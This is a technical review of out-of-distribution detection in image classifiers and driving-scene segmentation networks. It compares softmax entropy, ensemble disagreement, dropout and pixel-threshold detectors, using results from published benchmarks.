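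Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explain why confidence falls at all. Ignoring constant offsets, the last layer computes the logit of class i from a feature vector z and a weight vector wᵢ:

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ,

where zᵢ is the logit and θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. The length ‖z‖ reflects how strongly the image shows the features that the network uses to separate its classes. The cosine reflects whether those features occur in a familiar combination. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of them, or has them in an odd combination, so both quantities tend to be lower.

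If the weight vectors have length one and point in evenly spread directions, the top softmax value is roughly

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖(1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where θ is the smallest of the angles. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit and then gave it pictures of clothing. A typical digit had a feature length of about 9 and a cosine of 0.65, for which the formula gives 0.9999. One piece of clothing had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. The formula gives 0.61, and the network's actual top value was 0.56.

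The effect isn't reliable, even on such simple data. When they swapped the datasets, training on three kinds of clothing and testing on digits, the network confused digits with ankle boots, and two of the four digits they show received top values above 0.99.

A new kind of photograph tends to make ‖z‖ smaller, so low-dimensional examples, like the one with x = 5, are misleading. One or two input numbers contain little for a network to extract, and the obvious way to create an unfamiliar input is to scale up a familiar one, which makes ‖z‖ larger.

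Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in eight datasets. As images became noisier, more rotated or otherwise less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant, often close to the class proportions in the training set. The features shrank in the later layers, so the network's constant offsets largely determined the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

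This is encouraging for softmax entropy, but Kang and colleagues studied new conditions, in which the known labels still apply, so their results are weaker evidence about objects of unknown classes. The constant prediction may also have low entropy. If there were two classes and 90% of the training examples belonged to one of them, a network that fell back on those proportions would have an entropy of 0.33, about half the maximum.

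The theorems imply that no threshold on softmax confidence can catch every distant input to a ReLU network that meets their conditions. This matters most where input values have no natural limit, as with some medical measurements or readings from a faulty sensor. The theorems don't predict whether confidence will be high or low for a sofa on the road.

### A classifier learns what separates its classes

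Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence on ordinary images. They trained networks on five small image datasets and tested each network using the other four datasets as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a density model, which estimates how common a feature vector is in the training data, reached 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar inputs in high-confidence regions, together with familiar inputs that are hard to classify. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, between the density model and a perfect score, to *feature overlap*. This occurs when familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features in the last layer, so no score computed from those features can tell them apart.

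Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) build a broader argument on this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may call an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats. The training task gave the network no reason to learn any other features.

Suppose a small model distinguishes cats from dogs, and the difference between its dog and cat logits is w₁s + w₂t, where s measures snout length and t measures wing size. If p is the predicted probability of *dog* and y is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to w₂ is (p − y)t. Every cat and dog in the training set has t = 0, so this gradient is always zero and training never changes w₂. If w₂ started at zero, wing size does not affect the output, and an airplane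 whose nose gives s = 3 gets exactly the same output as a long-snouted dog with s = 3.

Real networks mix their features together, so the effect is less absolute. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a related result for idealised training on a single domain. A network trained this way only on X-rays discards the features that mark an image as an X-ray, since every training image has them and they don't help to identify a disease. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) trace part of the loss to the final weights. Small weights suppress features that do little to separate the known classes but could help to recognise an unknown one. Detection improved when they used the features from both before and after this weighting.

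If networks mostly respond to the features they have learned, they can detect a new object only by the absence of familiar features. Researchers call this the familiarity hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports it with experiments in which unfamiliar images were harder to detect when they kept more of the familiar features. An object is therefore hard to detect if it has new features in addition to the expected ones. According to *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new features that the network represents poorly.

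Li and colleagues produced such failures with real photographs. They trained a small network on cars and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its confidence that the dogs were trucks covered the same range as its confidence about real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Another network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, so Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the training data, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

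A network can usually separate two or three classes without learning many features, so these are extreme cases. Networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, have to learn many more. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them on three sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the networks still accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images, whether the score was the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, entropy or energy. They systematically failed to reject close-ups of striped textures. The largest network did better, but with the maximum softmax probability it still accepted between 45% and 56% of each unfamiliar set. On the newer tests in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every ordinary classifier also accepted most of the unfamiliar images at the same kind of threshold.

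Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers for detection is fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong as a practical verdict because some of the missing information is in the features. When they limited Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But these directions differed from one unfamiliar set to another, and a detector fitted only to familiar data can't identify the right ones. This also suggests that part of the 7.4 points that Pearce and colleagues attribute to overlap may come from the density model's failure to use the right directions.

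*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports the same gap with a different signal, the way a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled familiar and unfamiliar examples separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone did as well. Balachandran also found that a very poor result can come from a mistake in the test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.33, worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar class was in its training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.91.

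A score can also be useful without a guarantee. Pearce and colleagues cite AUROC values from 75% to 99% for softmax confidence in earlier work, whereas a score with no information about unfamiliarity would get about 50%. Li and colleagues themselves describe the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive with more elaborate scores. The cat-and-dog argument is most useful for predicting that misses will occur on new objects that share the features the network uses to separate its known classes. Those misses matter for an alarm in a car even if the score performs well on average.

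### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The opposite failure, at x = 0 in the opening example, has a simpler cause. Softmax entropy measures doubt about which of the known classes is correct. Li and colleagues call this *label uncertainty* and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. The two can occur in any combination:

| | Softmax favours one class | Softmax is spread over several classes |
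|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | A car in plain view: correctly no alarm | A distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a rider: false alarm |
| Unfamiliar object | A tiger labelled *person*: miss | A sofa with weak features of several classes: correct alarm |

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class, so several labels would be reasonable. Li and colleagues found that networks were much less certain about these images than about other familiar ones. Uncertainty separated these ambiguous images from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

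Better training won't and shouldn't remove this kind of uncertainty. If half the training examples at x = 0 belong to each class, the correct predicted probability there is 0.5. Pearce and colleagues note that such examples make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, because the network learns to give these familiar inputs the same low confidence that would otherwise distinguish unfamiliar ones.

In a street image, the ambiguous pixels can easily outnumber the unfamiliar ones. Suppose one familiar pixel in ten lies on the edge of an object or far down the road and has an entropy above 0.6. In a two-megapixel image, a threshold of 0.6 then produces about 200,000 false alarms. A cardboard box that covers 2,000 pixels would make up about 1% of the flagged area, even if the threshold flagged all of it. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also miss the box if the box's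 entropy is no higher than that of the edges.

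## Why an ensemble's members can agree on a wrong answer

Ideally, measuring disagreement among an ensemble's members would avoid both failures of softmax entropy. The members would give similarly uncertain predictions for an ambiguous but familiar input, so it wouldn't be flagged. Their predictions for an unfamiliar input would differ, so it would be flagged even if each prediction were confident. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning systems, describes disagreement as a sign of weak support in the training data, but warns against treating it as a complete anomaly score.

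Only experiments can show whether the members really do respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out.

### How disagreement arises and disappears

In the cat-and-dog model from the previous section, the logit difference is w₁s + w₂t, where s is snout length and t is wing size. Training never changes w₂, so each ensemble member keeps its own random starting value, and members can disagree as a result. Suppose two members both learn w₁ = 1 but have w₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1.5. They give identical answers for every cat and dog. For an airplane with s = 3 and t = 4, their logit differences are 5 and −3, so one member is 99% confident of *dog* and the other is 95% confident of *cat*, which would trigger an alarm based on disagreement.

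Two common training practices remove this disagreement. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and nothing in the data pushes w₂ back up, so it ends near zero in both members. Both then label the airplane a dog with 95% confidence. Starting every member from the same pretrained network has a similar effect, because it gives w₂ the same value in all of them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* that earlier ways of building ensembles produced members with limited diversity.

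Softmax can also hide differences between the members' logits. Suppose an ensemble consists of three versions of the one-number classifier from the previous section, with logits of ±1.8x, ±2x and ±2.2x. At the familiar input x = 0.5, their softmax values for class A are 0.858, 0.881 and 0.900. At the unfamiliar input x = 5, their top logits are 9, 10 and 11, which is ten times the spread at x = 0.5, but all three softmax values exceed 0.99999998. The variance of these values is almost zero, so a detector that scores inputs by it would rank the familiar input as more anomalous.

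Averaging the predictions doesn't help when the members confidently agree on a wrong answer. If every member assigns the same class a probability of at least 0.99, so does the average, and its entropy stays low.

The supplement to *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) shows a street scene from StreetHazards in which a network labels a large unknown object as a car with high confidence. The members of a deep ensemble give nearly the same labels, so measuring their disagreement essentially fails to detect the object. The paper's alternative is a single network with several output heads that use context at different scales. It often gave better uncertainty estimates than a regular ensemble, with much less computation.

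One way to check an ensemble for this problem is to compute its *average wrong agreement*, which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines as the share of comparisons in which two members give the same wrong label. Five members form ten pairs, so three test images yield 30 comparisons. If the two members give the same wrong label in 12 of them, the value is 0.4. For objects of unknown classes, every label is wrong, so the measure is how often two members agree.

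### Tests on whole images

Xia and Bouganis tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members can be used to detect unfamiliar images. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 200 ImageNet classes with different random seeds. They used nine sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from wildlife photographs to colonoscopy frames and random noise. Mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree, detected these images less well than the entropy of a single network.

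| Score | FPR95, mean over nine sets |
|---|---|
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 78.8% |
| Entropy of one network | 62.1% |
| Entropy of the ensemble's average prediction | 58.0% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 57.5% |
| Energy of one network | 47.7% |
| Average of the members' energies | 43.4% |

On the wildlife photographs the gap was larger still, with 90% for mutual information and 59% for single-network entropy.

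The decomposition of entropy explains much of this. The entropy of the average prediction can't exceed ln K, so the mutual information I has an upper limit:

I ≤ ln K − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

The more uncertain the individual members are, the less they can disagree. Two members that predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have a mutual information of 0.64. Two that predict (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) also favour opposite classes, but their mutual information is only 0.08. The individual networks were uncertain about many of the unfamiliar photographs, which raised the networks' entropy and limited their disagreement. On most of the sets Xia and Bouganis examined in detail, familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy had about the same mutual information, so it added little information beyond the entropy.

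The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained ResNet had classified them confidently. Mutual information was the best of the scores on this set. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member was more confident on these images, which left more room for the members to disagree. This is encouraging because entropy misses confident mistakes. But an image chosen because it misled one network may not mislead others in the same way. Mutual information would still miss a sofa that most networks label *car*, because the members would not disagree.

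Ensembles still improved detection when Xia and Bouganis averaged the members' scores. They explain this by treating each member as a separate detector with its own mistakes. Suppose two detectors assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct verdict. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65, but the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging the probabilities never gives a higher log loss than the members' mean, though the best member may still do better. The guarantee doesn't extend to FPR95.

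Abe, Buchanan and colleagues concluded in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single larger network of similar accuracy can match an ensemble's advantages on unfamiliar data. Xia and Bouganis note that some of their results resemble those in that paper, although the two teams frame the question differently and reach different conclusions.

Networks with nearly identical accuracy can differ greatly as detectors. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the DenseNet121 classifier on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. Their accuracies ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%. With RankFeat, a score that first removes the dominant component of the network's features, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as normal ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. RankFeat did better than the energy score on some of the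 networks and worse on others. With the maximum softmax probability, the share ranged only from 55.7% to 61.0% on the wildlife photographs, so the extreme range reflects RankFeat more than ensembles in general.

Fang and colleagues explain the differences by the *loss landscape*, the way a network's error changes with its weights. Training from different seeds produces different sets of weights, which all have low loss on familiar data but can have very different losses on unfamiliar data. A test on one trained network may therefore be misleading, so it is better to compare detectors across several seeds.

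One recommendation is to average the members' logits or features before computing the score, which improved detection and made the results more stable. Combining separate yes-or-no outputs can accumulate errors. If five detectors each independently raise false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, and any one of them can trigger the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Agreement has been more reliable for estimating a classifier's accuracy on a whole unlabeled dataset than for detecting unknown objects. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations between agreement and actual accuracy of 0.93 on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 0.98 on microscope images of cells. Those images still belong to known classes. An average over a dataset can also be informative even when agreement is misleading on many individual images, but a detector of unknown objects has to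 be right about each image.

### Larger networks and shared training

Disagreement between ensemble members may shrink as the networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each member averages J independent predictions in this way, the variance between members falls by a factor of J. In the earlier three-member example, J = 10 would reduce the variance for each class from 0.107 to 0.011 and the mutual information from 0.245 to about 0.02. Both approach zero as J grows.

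The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The more trees each forest had, the less the forests differed from one another. Some of this convergence is desirable, because the larger forests also came closer to the true function. But averaging removes only errors that differ from tree to tree, so if all the trees shared an error, the forests would agree on it more closely as they grew.

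*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between ensemble members falls as a power of model size, but more slowly than the error that comes from the models' limited capacity. Ensembles therefore capture a growing share of the total uncertainty as models get larger. Disagreement still doesn't reveal the capacity error, because every member has the same limitation.

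The paper also finds that diversity falls when members share more of their training before separating. If this carries over to image segmentation, five copies fine-tuned from one pretrained network will be less diverse than five networks trained separately from the start. This is a drawback for someone adding an alarm to a finished network, because fine-tuned copies take the least compute to train.

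Another approach is to train members to disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) attaches several output heads to frozen networks that classify satellite images, and rewards the heads for disagreeing on blurred images. With 15 heads on three transformer-style networks, FPR95 was 7.6 points lower on one set of unfamiliar aerial images and 6.9 points lower on another than for an ensemble that differed only in lacking this reward. With another type of network, the gains were only 2.3 and 0.8 points. The alarm used the maximum softmax probability, so the extra disagreement apparently helped by making the average prediction less confident. Heads trained to disagree about blurred images may not disagree about a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa.

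### Ensembles on street images

Results for single pixels look much worse. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, Chan and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of segmentation networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. They used mutual information as the anomaly score for both. The table compares their AUPRC with that of the maximum softmax probability and of random guessing.

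| Test set | Guessing | Ensemble | Dropout | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4% | 17.7% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.3% | 0.3% | 14.4% | 5.6% |
| Lost and Found | 0.8% | 2.9% | 36.2% | 30.1% |

The ensemble was barely better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21 and no better on the Fishyscapes images. Its FPR95 was between 77% and 91% on the four sets, where guessing would give 95%.

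A September 2026 comparison by Varghese and colleagues lists the same 2.9% and 30.1% for Lost and Found, but it takes them from the benchmark, so they are measurements from 2021. *Unmasking Anomalies* (2023) reports 16.0% and 4.7% for an ensemble on the anomaly and obstacle tracks, against 40.4% and 43.4% for the maximum softmax probability. These numbers may also come from the benchmark's creators, so they are weak evidence that the result has been independently replicated.

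Mutual information can't fully explain the ensemble's poor results, because dropout used the same score and beat the maximum softmax probability on Lost and Found. Dropout did this with a weaker network, which had a mean IoU of 80.3% on Cityscapes, compared with 90.3% for the network behind the softmax score. Chan and colleagues don't specify the ensemble's architecture or number of members, so its networks may have been weaker still. Their printed formula also has a sign error, which would add the members' average entropy instead of subtracting it. They probably calculated the score correctly, since a sum of two entropies should have performed much more like ordinary entropy.

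Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2023) make a more controlled comparison in *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation*. They trained three copies of the same strong network, DeepLabV3+ with a WideResNet38 backbone, from different seeds. They compare the ensemble's score, which they call "consensus" but give no formula for, with the softmax entropy of a single network.

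| Test set | AUPRC, ensemble | AUPRC, entropy | FPR95, ensemble | FPR95, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On Lost and Found, the ensemble's AUPRC is far lower, yet its FPR95 is almost as good. The two measures depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose an image has 100 anomalous and 10,000 normal pixels, and two detectors have each flagged 2,000 normal pixels by the time they catch 95 anomalous ones. Both have an FPR95 of 20%. But if the first had flagged 50 normal pixels when it had caught 50 anomalous ones, and the second had flagged 1,000, their precisions would be 0.50 and about 0.05.

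The three networks therefore disagreed more about nearly all the anomalous pixels than about roughly three quarters of the normal ones. But some normal pixels had the highest scores of all. On Lost and Found, the only normal pixels that count are road surface, so the ensemble must have disagreed strongly about parts of the road. This plausibly happened near the kerb, where separately trained networks may draw the border between road and sidewalk differently. If two confident members predict *road* and a third predicts *sidewalk*, mutual information is 0.64, however familiar the kerb is.

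The poor results are thus evidence against particular disagreement scores, and perhaps against one badly chosen set of networks, more than against ensembles in general. Neither team reports results for averaging the members' entropies or energies, which worked best on whole images. Until someone tests averaging on street scenes, the extra computation an ensemble needs is hard to justify for a pixel-level alarm.

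Monte Carlo dropout has stronger support. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk compared it with entropy on the architecture Gummadi and colleagues used. On Lost and Found, dropout raised AUPRC from 0.46 to 0.55 and lowered FPR95 from 0.35 to 0.21. On Fishyscapes validation images, it did slightly worse than entropy on both measures, with an AUPRC of 0.26 against 0.28 and an FPR95 of 0.23 against 0.18.

The dropout score was the sum of the class variances. Mutual information did worse, possibly because it gives more weight to small differences in improbable classes, as the approximation in the section on uncertainty scores shows. Dropout improved on entropy on one of the two datasets but took about 14 times as long, at 33.5 seconds per image compared with 2.4.

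## Finding what pixel-by-pixel thresholds miss

An ensemble provides extra evidence by running more networks, but a single network's output already contains evidence that an entropy threshold doesn't use. The threshold is applied to each pixel's entropy alone, without the pixel's predicted label or any information from its surroundings. Someone looking at the label map and the entropy map together may therefore see an unknown object that no threshold can separate from the road.

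### Reading the two maps together

An entropy map colours each pixel by its softmax entropy. *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink, 2020) shows it beside the label map, the human annotation and a quality rating for each predicted segment, which is a good layout for inspection. Using the same colour scale for every image helps, because software that stretches the colours to fit each image can make the entropy at an ordinary kerb look high. Drawing the class borders from the label map on top of the entropy map also makes it easier to recognise high entropy that merely follows a border.

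The made-up strip below crosses a street from left to right, with a crate on the road. Entropy is normalised to a range of 0 to 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | sidewalk | sidewalk | sidewalk | road | road | crate | crate | crate | crate | road | road | road |
| Label | sidewalk | sidewalk | sidewalk | road | road | car | wall | wall | person | road | road | road |
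| Entropy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.1 flags the crate but also raises a false alarm at the kerb (pixels 3 and 4). A threshold of 0.2 misses the crate and still raises the false alarm. No threshold can flag the crate without the kerb, because the kerb has the higher entropy.

The label map makes the two easy to tell apart. Pixels 3 and 4 lie where sidewalk meets road, and a nearly even split between those two classes is normal there. (An exactly even split between two of 19 classes has a normalised entropy of ln 2 / ln 19, or 0.24.) Pixels 6 to 9 have three different labels between them and road on both sides, a pattern that is rare for familiar objects.

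### Typical errors

The most conspicuous error is false alarms along borders between familiar classes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Standardized Max Logits* that pixels where the predicted class changes tend to have lower confidence than others. This is hard to avoid, because if the network assigns high probability to road on one side and to sidewalk on the other, the two softmax values have to cross somewhere in between.

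The normal amount of entropy at a border depends on which classes meet there. Gummadi and colleagues expect a lot where grass meets a bush and very little where grass meets a building. The same value can therefore be normal in one place and suspicious in another, but a single threshold flags both or neither.

The maximum logit has a related problem. Jung and colleagues found that its usual range differs between predicted classes. On Fishyscapes Static, unknown objects that the network labelled *road* could have higher maximum logits than real trains, so a threshold low enough to avoid flagging the trains would miss those objects.

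Entropy is often low inside an unknown object. Histograms from Gummadi and colleagues show that an unmodified network's entropy on unknown objects is skewed towards low values. If only the outline of an object has high entropy, a threshold produces a ring or a few fragments instead of the whole object. Even the outline can be missing. Jung and colleagues show an example in which a network labelled dogs on a road as *road*, the same label it gave everything around them.

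A network can also label an unknown object as patches of several classes, since the object's parts may resemble different familiar things. Poor segmentation is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the object is unknown. Oberdiek and colleagues tested a network trained on Cityscapes on a dataset that includes highways and countryside. It segmented a tractor, which was not among its training classes, very poorly. It also did badly on a truck, even though trucks were one of those classes.

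Tiny objects are hard to tell from meaningless specks, because a distant object can be the same size as a speck. Jung and colleagues describe isolated pixels, both on borders and away from them, whose scores differ sharply from their neighbours'. Chan and colleagues measured datasets for the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark and found that the average object in Lost and Found covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels of a two-megapixel picture. The standard deviation is twice that, so a few large objects raise the average and many others are much smaller.

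Detectors that don't rely on softmax entropy make these errors too. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) shows a newer detector that gives an unknown object high scores. A low threshold still leaves fragments and false alarms, and a high one causes misses. *OoDDINO* reports background noise and broken-up objects in two other detectors that score single pixels. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that even detectors that predict whole regions raise false alarms on trees and sky.

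Varghese and colleagues' detector looks for places where a general-purpose model has low confidence that the image shows road. They list false alarms from imprecise road edges, small specks, the hood of the camera's own car and manhole covers. Most of the detector's scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold makes little difference. They also tried removing false alarms pixel by pixel, but this could break a detected object into pieces.

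The best current detectors make far fewer such errors. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists four detectors with an FPR95 of 0.1% or less on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track. None of them simply thresholds the output of an unmodified network.

### One network at seven thresholds

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk measured how well a plain entropy threshold detects whole objects. They took a DeepLabV3+ network trained on Cityscapes and ran it unmodified on the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found. They flagged every pixel whose normalised entropy reached the threshold and joined neighbouring flagged pixels into segments. A segment counted as a hit if it overlapped an annotated object at all. They evaluated only the road and the objects on it, so alarms on buildings or trees were not counted.

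| Threshold | False alarms | False alarms per image | Missed objects | Share of objects missed | Road pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33,584 | 28 | 77 | 5% | 7.60% |
| 0.2 | 19,456 | 16 | 136 | 8% | 2.48% |
| 0.3 | 7,349 | 6.1 | 218 | 13% | 0.38% |
| 0.4 | 3,214 | 2.7 | 377 | 23% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 809 | 0.7 | 662 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 158 | 0.1 | 1,084 | 65% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,511 | 91% | under 0.01% |

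The shares assume about 1,660 objects in all, which is the total that the paper's error counts and F1 scores imply.

None of these thresholds would be much use in a car. At 0.3, a system that processed ten images per second would raise about 60 false alarms every second and still miss one object in eight. At 0.7, it would raise almost no false alarms but also detect almost no objects. Thresholds below 0.3 also reduce the network's performance on its main task if flagged pixels lose their labels. At 0.2, mean IoU on the Cityscapes validation images fell by five points.

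The best threshold depends on the measure. A threshold of 0.6 gives the fewest total errors, 1,242, but misses two thirds of the objects. A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest F1, 0.58, and misses 40% of them. (The counts at 0.6 give an F1 of about 0.48, but the paper prints a higher value, apparently by mistake.) Both measures treat a false alarm and a missed object as equally bad, which is hard to defend for a car.

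The entropies of road and object pixels overlap. The median was 0.02 for road pixels and 0.29 for object pixels, so entropy does help distinguish them. But a tenth of the object pixels were at or below 0.04, while a quarter of the road pixels were at or above it. A threshold classifies all pixels with the same entropy the same way, so any threshold will misclassify some pixels.

The normalised scale helps explain why misses rise so steeply. With 19 classes, a normalised entropy of t corresponds to probability spread evenly over 19ᵗ classes. A threshold of 0.3 therefore corresponds to an even spread over 2.4 classes, 0.5 to 4.4 and 0.7 to 7.9. A kerb pixel split evenly between road and sidewalk has an entropy of 0.24, so it sets off the alarm at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.3. At 0.5, the alarm would miss a crate even if the network split every crate pixel evenly among four classes,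 which gives an entropy of 0.47.

Counting flagged pixels makes the threshold look much better than counting false alarms does. A threshold of 0.3 flagged only 0.38% of the road. Objects make up about 0.7% of the scored pixels, and roughly half of their pixels passed the threshold, so about half of all flagged pixels belonged to objects. Yet the threshold produced 7,349 false alarms and detected about 1,440 objects.

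The false alarms must have been small. The scored road covers about 15% of an average image, so 0.38% of it is about 1,200 pixels. Divided among six false alarms, that is at most 200 pixels each on average. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk count even a single stray pixel as a false alarm. A minimum size would improve their figures considerably, but they decided against one because it would also discard small objects.

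Their rule for a hit is equally generous, since one flagged pixel is enough. A crate that the network confidently labels *car* still counts as found if its outline has enough entropy. For entropy to stay below 0.1, the top softmax value has to exceed 0.91, and it did at every pixel of the 77 objects missed at that threshold. Entropy usually rises where the label changes, so most of these objects were probably labelled *road*, like the dogs that Jung and colleagues show.

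### A dog that a threshold misses

Gummadi and colleagues open their paper with a Fishyscapes scene that contains a dog, shown with its label map, its entropy map and the result of their own method, MEMOS. They point out that the dog is hard to pick out by thresholding the entropy map, although the label and entropy maps together contain all the information needed to find it.

The design of MEMOS supports them. Its detector is a small network whose only inputs are two maps, one of the predicted class at each pixel and one of the entropy. It marks the dog as one connected region without receiving the photograph, so the evidence for the dog must be in those maps, even if a detector has to learn from other images how to use it.

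The same detector also marks the mirror of a bus as an unknown object, so a familiar thing can produce a similar pattern. The maps probably come from a network fine-tuned to give higher entropy on blurred objects, since MEMOS includes that step. An unmodified network might show the dog less clearly.

The threshold sweep gives broader evidence and used an unmodified network. At a threshold of 0.3, most of the false alarms could be recognised from the network's softmax output. A simple classifier using only features of that output cut them from 7,349 to 412, while misses rose from 218 to 302.

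### Three reasons for a miss

When a threshold misses an object, the output may contain evidence that the threshold discarded, it may contain no evidence, or the network may have labelled the object correctly but in the wrong position. The maps look different in each case.

| Reason for the miss | Label map | Entropy map | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold discards evidence | Patches of several classes, or a class with an implausible size or shape | Raised for that place, but no higher than at ordinary borders | The dog in the MEMOS figure |
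| The output contains no evidence | One wrong class with a plausible shape, or the same class as the surroundings | Low, apart perhaps from a normal outline | A dog that the network labels *road* |
| A known object is in the wrong place | The correct class | Low, with a normal outline | A child in the driving lane |

Telling them apart requires test images with annotated objects. It makes sense to check first whether the network labelled the object correctly. If it did, the object is a known one in the wrong place, and low entropy is the right result. This matters for Lost and Found, where some obstacles are children and bicycles. Chan and colleagues removed these and some invalid annotations for SegmentMeIfYouCan, which reduced the test set from 1,864 objects to 1,709. The sweep used all 1,203 images, so some of its "missed" objects may be children whom the network correctly labelled *person*.

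If the label is wrong, the next step is to hide the photograph and try to find the object using only the two maps. A *car* the size of a shoebox would be evidence, as would three classes within a small area of road. If the region looks like an ordinary part of the scene, the maps probably contain no evidence of the object.

This check is less subjective if it measures the share of the object's pixels that have its most common label and the median entropy of its interior, leaving out a few pixels along the edge. In the strip, the most common label covers only half of the crate. An object with one label throughout and an interior entropy of 0.02, the median for road, would give a detector very little evidence that the object is unfamiliar.

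Someone who has seen the photograph can easily see traces of an object in a map, so the check is more convincing when the person checking hasn't seen it and some images without anomalies are mixed in. A stronger test is to train a small model on the two maps and try it on objects it hasn't seen. Detecting them shows that the maps contain the evidence, but a failure is less conclusive because the model may have been too weak or had too few examples.

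### What can be done in each case

If the threshold discards evidence, comparing each pixel with its neighbours or training a small detector on the predictions can make better use of the network's output without changing the network. These detectors add little computation and can work even when the network's internals are inaccessible.

They can't help with an object that leaves no trace in the output. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this either. At 0.1, the sweep already had 28 false alarms per image and still missed 77 objects. In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) argue that the network's intermediate features contain richer information than its logits or softmax values.

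A detector for these objects therefore needs other information, such as those features, the photograph itself or readings from a depth sensor. Retraining the network with example anomalies may also help, because it changes the output. None of these methods is certain to work. Features can also be nearly the same for a familiar and an unfamiliar object, as they were for the dogs and cats in the earlier experiments, though a layer closer to the image may still separate them.

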